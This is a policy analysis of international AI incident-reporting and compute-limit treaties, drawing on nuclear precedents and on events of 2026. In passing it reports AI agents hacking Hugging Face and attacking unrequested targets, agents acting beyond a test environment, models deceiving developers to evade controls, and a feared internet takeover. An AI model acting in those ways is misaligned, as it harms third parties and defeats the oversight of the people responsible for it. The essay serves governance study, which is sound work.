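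By the study's conditions, AI looks worse placed for international cooperation than nuclear power was in 1986. It has no trusted agency, its accidents are hard to attribute, and the main rivals are competing to develop it. An accident by itself could meet only the condition of cross-border harm. The Option Space therefore expects narrow responses to particular incidents rather than one comprehensive treaty, and recommends using small incidents to prepare for larger ones.

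### Accidents of different kinds

A failure inside one laboratory would probably resemble Three Mile Island, or the 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant that the director of Chernobyl never heard about. It might harm few people outside, but other laboratories could be about to make the same mistake. They would need the technical details quickly, and the laboratory that had the accident would have little wish to give them to competitors. The nuclear precedent for handling this is INPO's reviews of American power plants, backed by the regulator. Foreign governments would have no damage of their own to complain about, as they did when Chernobyl's fallout contaminated milk, so a treaty would be unlikely unless the system had escaped across a border.

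If an AI system disrupted banks or electricity in several countries, governments would have much stronger reasons to cooperate. They would want to know whether the disruption was still spreading and how to stop it. An agreement like the Assistance Convention could help by setting terms in advance for foreign specialists to work on a damaged network. But a government might hesitate to give a rival's engineers access to its power grid.

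A country that loses its electricity because of a foreign AI system might also suspect an attack, whereas Sweden did not think the Soviet Union had caused the Chernobyl explosion deliberately to harm it. That suspicion could leave the two countries' governments least willing to trust each other in the hours when a warning would be most useful.

If a military AI system made an error, such as an autonomous weapon firing on a foreign ship, the state operating it would hold most of the facts and would want to keep them secret. In 1986 the nuclear powers refused to accept a duty to report accidents with their weapons, and it was fairly clear which accidents that exempted. A similar exception for military AI could exempt many more, since the armed forces may use the same models as everyone else.

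Yet a government might report this kind of accident sooner than a laboratory failure, because it would urgently want its rival to believe that the shot was a mistake. Gorbachev's prompt message to Reagan about the submarine K-219 shows that a leader may report an accident to a rival without a treaty. Klyman and Piliero suggest building on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted how ships behaved near one another but not what either navy could build. They think its notification rules could be adapted to dangerous AI incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

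Even if a government promptly reported that its AI weapon had attacked by accident, the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it. A government could easily make the same claim to excuse a deliberate attack, and the evidence that could prove the claim true would show the other side how the weapon works.

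## Would an AI accident bring limits on development or only duties to report?

AI companies already have to report serious incidents to regulators in the European Union and California. Lawmakers wrote these rules before any AI disaster, whereas a general treaty on reporting nuclear accidents came only after Chernobyl. But no treaty requires a government to warn other countries that an AI system has got out of control, and none limits how capable a system a state may build.

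### Reporting laws in late 2026

The main laws cover developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The laws differ in what counts as an incident and how quickly a company must report one.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
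| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Some deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if the danger is imminent |

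Companies sign the code of practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU act. Its deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. OpenAI reportedly didn't notice for days that its models were hacking Hugging Face, so a five-day limit can allow a much longer delay. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

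California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

These laws do little to inform foreign governments. The EU act provides for national regulators to pass some reports to the European Commission, so information can cross borders within the EU. California's emergency office may choose to send a report to the federal government, which has no duty to tell anyone else.

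Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the new channel between the United States and China an "incident reporting hotline" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), although neither government promised to report anything. It is unclear whether the channel is working yet.

The nearest thing to an international promise is a declaration that nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November. The governments included Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China and Google did not sign. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". But on particular incidents, they only "recognize the value" of telling one another promptly and of exploring whether a new mechanism would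 help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. That is hard to dispute on reporting, because the declaration sets no deadline and does not say whom to call.

### The 1986 treaty rewritten for AI

Diplomats who wanted a binding treaty quickly could start from the Early Notification Convention. Its duty to warn applies when a listed facility releases radioactive material that may cross a border and could matter to another state's safety. An AI treaty would need an equivalent for each of these conditions.

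An AI treaty's list could identify models by the number of calculations used to train them, as regulators already do. The EU act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations need its strictest rules, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. This test is simple, but it would miss smaller models, which criminals can also use to do harm. Where the nuclear treaty refers to a release of radioactive material, the AI treaty could refer to a model acting on outside computers without permission, or to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It should probably also cover a failure that cuts off a service other countries depend on.

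A country reporting a nuclear accident has to say when and where it happened and what is escaping. After an AI accident, other countries would mainly need to know how to find the same system in their own networks. They would need the internet addresses and accounts it had used, the software flaws it had exploited, and whether any copies were still running. Some of this is dangerous to publish because attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw. The treaty could therefore require an immediate general warning and let governments restrict the technical details until engineers had fixed the flaw.

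Sending a warning requires only a contact point in each country, staffed at all hours. The Paris signatories suggested building on existing arrangements for cybersecurity incidents, which seems sensible, since many AI accidents would first look like cyberattacks. But the IAEA also had experts who could explain a report to countries without nuclear specialists, and somebody would have to do the same for AI.

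Military systems would probably get the same exemption that nuclear weapons got in 1986. The EU act already leaves out systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Negotiators could keep this exemption narrow by applying it to military uses instead of whole models. If a company sold the same model to an army and to hospitals, a failure in the hospitals would still have to be reported.

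Such a treaty would probably not have required a warning about either of the best-known incidents of July 2026. In the Hugging Face hack, both the models and the victim were American, so an American official could have argued that the hack crossed no border, although people worldwide use files from Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute's incident did cross a border, since agents in a British test acted on an American platform. But the institute found no resulting harm, so it is doubtful that the incident was significant enough to another state to require a warning. Because the models were American, the treaty would also have to specify whether Britain or the United States was responsible for giving the warning.

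But these incidents worried governments because of what a more capable system might do next time. The Paris Declaration addresses this better than a copy of the 1986 treaty would, because it covers "material precursor signals of serious harm". A warning could therefore be due before anyone has suffered damage.

### Who decides that an incident matters?

Under the 1986 convention, the state that has the accident first judges whether it must warn others. With AI, a company would make the first judgement. It could decide that its model had only misbehaved in a test, or that an outside hacker was to blame. If it reported the incident, its government could still conclude that other countries were not at risk. Either could make an honest mistake, and both might have reasons to keep quiet.

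An AI treaty could reduce this discretion with a visible trigger, like the one Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed in 1986. The treaty could require a warning whenever a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, or whenever a government orders emergency measures because of a model. Officials would find it harder to dispute whether one of these steps had been taken than whether an incident was significant. But a company might keep a dangerous model running longer to avoid triggering a warning.

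Other countries could also look for accidents themselves, as Swedish laboratories did with their air filters. If banks, software platforms and companies that rent out computers shared their records, investigators might see the same AI agents at work in several countries. But they would probably still need the developer's records to prove whose model the agents ran on. Without those records, investigators could meet a denial, as the scientists who traced the ruthenium cloud did.

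*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each frontier AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access that its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Like the IAEA's team at Zaporizhzhia, they would depend on whoever controls the site for access. A company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave, so governments would need to make the access compulsory before other countries could rely on it.

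### What a crisis could change

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) from the London institute Chatham House, argues that a crisis could open the way to binding international rules, which it considers close to impossible now. The United States sees no reason to limit its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that would let outsiders see its companies' model weights and training methods. According to the paper, a crisis would force governments to decide quickly and make it harder for any one of them to block an agreement.

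Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises often lead to rules of some kind, but that the quality of those rules depends on what people have prepared. They want diplomats to draft treaties in advance, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They also want governments to give their AI safety institutes the legal power to act in an emergency, develop ways to shut models down, and set up informal contacts between experts in rival countries. This advice fits the history of the two 1986 conventions, whose negotiators started from existing drafts.

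The paper cites Chernobyl as a disaster that led to international rules. But the rules it mentions are nuclear safety norms and transparency duties, so they don't show that a crisis can bring limits on a technology. The financial crisis of 2007–08, another of its examples, is better evidence. It led to the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital and so limit how far they can expand with borrowed money. Governments imposed these limits even though banks in different countries compete, as AI developers do.

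There are two reasons to expect less from an AI crisis than from the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks and regulators had been agreeing on capital rules since 1988, so they could tighten an existing system. Governments also didn't expect risky lending to give them a military advantage over their rivals, whereas Washington and Beijing hope for a similar advantage from AI.

An accident would not by itself remove the two objections that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. A treaty on warnings would avoid both, since it would neither slow American companies nor expose Chinese model weights. That makes it the most likely first result. Reviews by outside experts might follow if governments could agree on who would carry them out. Limits would be harder to agree on, because even a badly frightened government would need enough confidence that its rival would hold back too. An accident could also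 intensify the rivalry if each government concluded that it had to master the technology before the other did.

People who want limits can reasonably worry that a reporting treaty would use up the opportunity to get them. Ministers could say that they had acted, and the public might lose interest before the harder talks began. After Fukushima, opponents of compulsory safety reviews blocked them in less than six months. But reporting could also make limits easier to adopt later. Before two governments can enforce a ban on dangerous systems, they have to agree on what a dangerous incident is and get used to inspections. Whether limits would follow depends on politics, and the example of the nuclear safety treaties is discouraging.

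### A proposal for limits before an accident

Some researchers think that waiting for a disaster is too dangerous, because the first real disaster with superintelligence might be impossible to recover from. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such systems could wipe out humanity. People could go on using existing AI, but the agreement would limit the training of new models:

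| Calculations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed freely |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times as many as the ban would allow. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Better methods also make models more capable for the same amount of training, so the agreement would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

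The coalition would check the limits on training by tracking AI chips. Frontier training needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and officials would register new ones as they left the factory. Inspectors would then visit data centres to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might do some of this checking. China and the United States could each check on the other by their own means, so neither would have to trust an international body completely.

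Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second at half its top speed, so someone running 16 in secret would pass the lower limit of 10²² calculations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors could therefore enforce the ban fairly well by looking for large groups of chips, unless somebody managed to link many small groups together. They would have much more trouble catching a person who trained a medium-sized model without approval.

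This partly answers Afina and Lewis's objection that inspectors can't verify software as they verify uranium, because chips are physical objects and large numbers of them use a great deal of electricity. But the objection still applies to the ban on research. Developing a better training method may take only a few people and a modest number of chips, which satellites couldn't detect. Scher and colleagues point to earlier restrictions on research into nuclear and chemical weapons. Those are useful precedents, but better AI has far more commercial uses than better chemical weapons do.

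Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would lose useful inventions, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and monitoring might give governments new ways to control people. They also accept that the political will doesn't yet exist. Part of their aim is to have a draft ready for when leaders want one, which is close to what Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. The two groups disagree about the risk of waiting. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and training to need fewer of them, so an agreement that inspectors could enforce now may be unenforceable after an accident.

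### Calls to slow down in autumn 2026

The events of September 2026 tested how much restraint is possible before a disaster. On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in the Hugging Face hack, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

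By that evening, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed his essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also said his company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

It was less clear what they had agreed to. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second would need help from governments, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult for competing companies.

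The third step matters more than its position suggests. Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. He hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. But Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If they are right, and the lead hasn't grown since, American companies could safely get at most half the time Amodei wants, and the rest would depend on China.

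Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He agreed that competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not think the industry should police itself. Sacks's challenge is less fair than it sounds, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Karpf's objection is stronger, because even a sincere company has an interest in rules that favour it when it is ahead, so someone else should write them.

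Many national leaders also called for action, but not for a slowdown. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website. They asked for compulsory testing before companies release models, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest proposal was an international institution that could call states together when AI passed certain levels of capability. Such a meeting could take place before an accident, which the 1986 treaties did not provide for. But the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" creating the institution, and did not say what states would have to do once they met.

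At the UN that week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then told the Security Council that they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to license AI systems and halt recursive self-improvement. Xi Jinping, visiting Washington a few days later, said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). His statement was more cautious than Trump's, but it was not an offer to slow development.

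On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

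By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require such evaluators and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the Paris Declaration, developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training, but did not say when they would use the mechanisms.

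An incident that hurt nobody led rival companies to say publicly that they should slow down, an effect Three Mile Island did not have on reactor builders. It also led to many new procedures within four months. But neither the leaders' call nor the Paris Declaration limits how much computing power a developer may use or bans any system. A company withholding a finished model while its rivals release theirs would be better evidence of restraint, especially if that company were Chinese.
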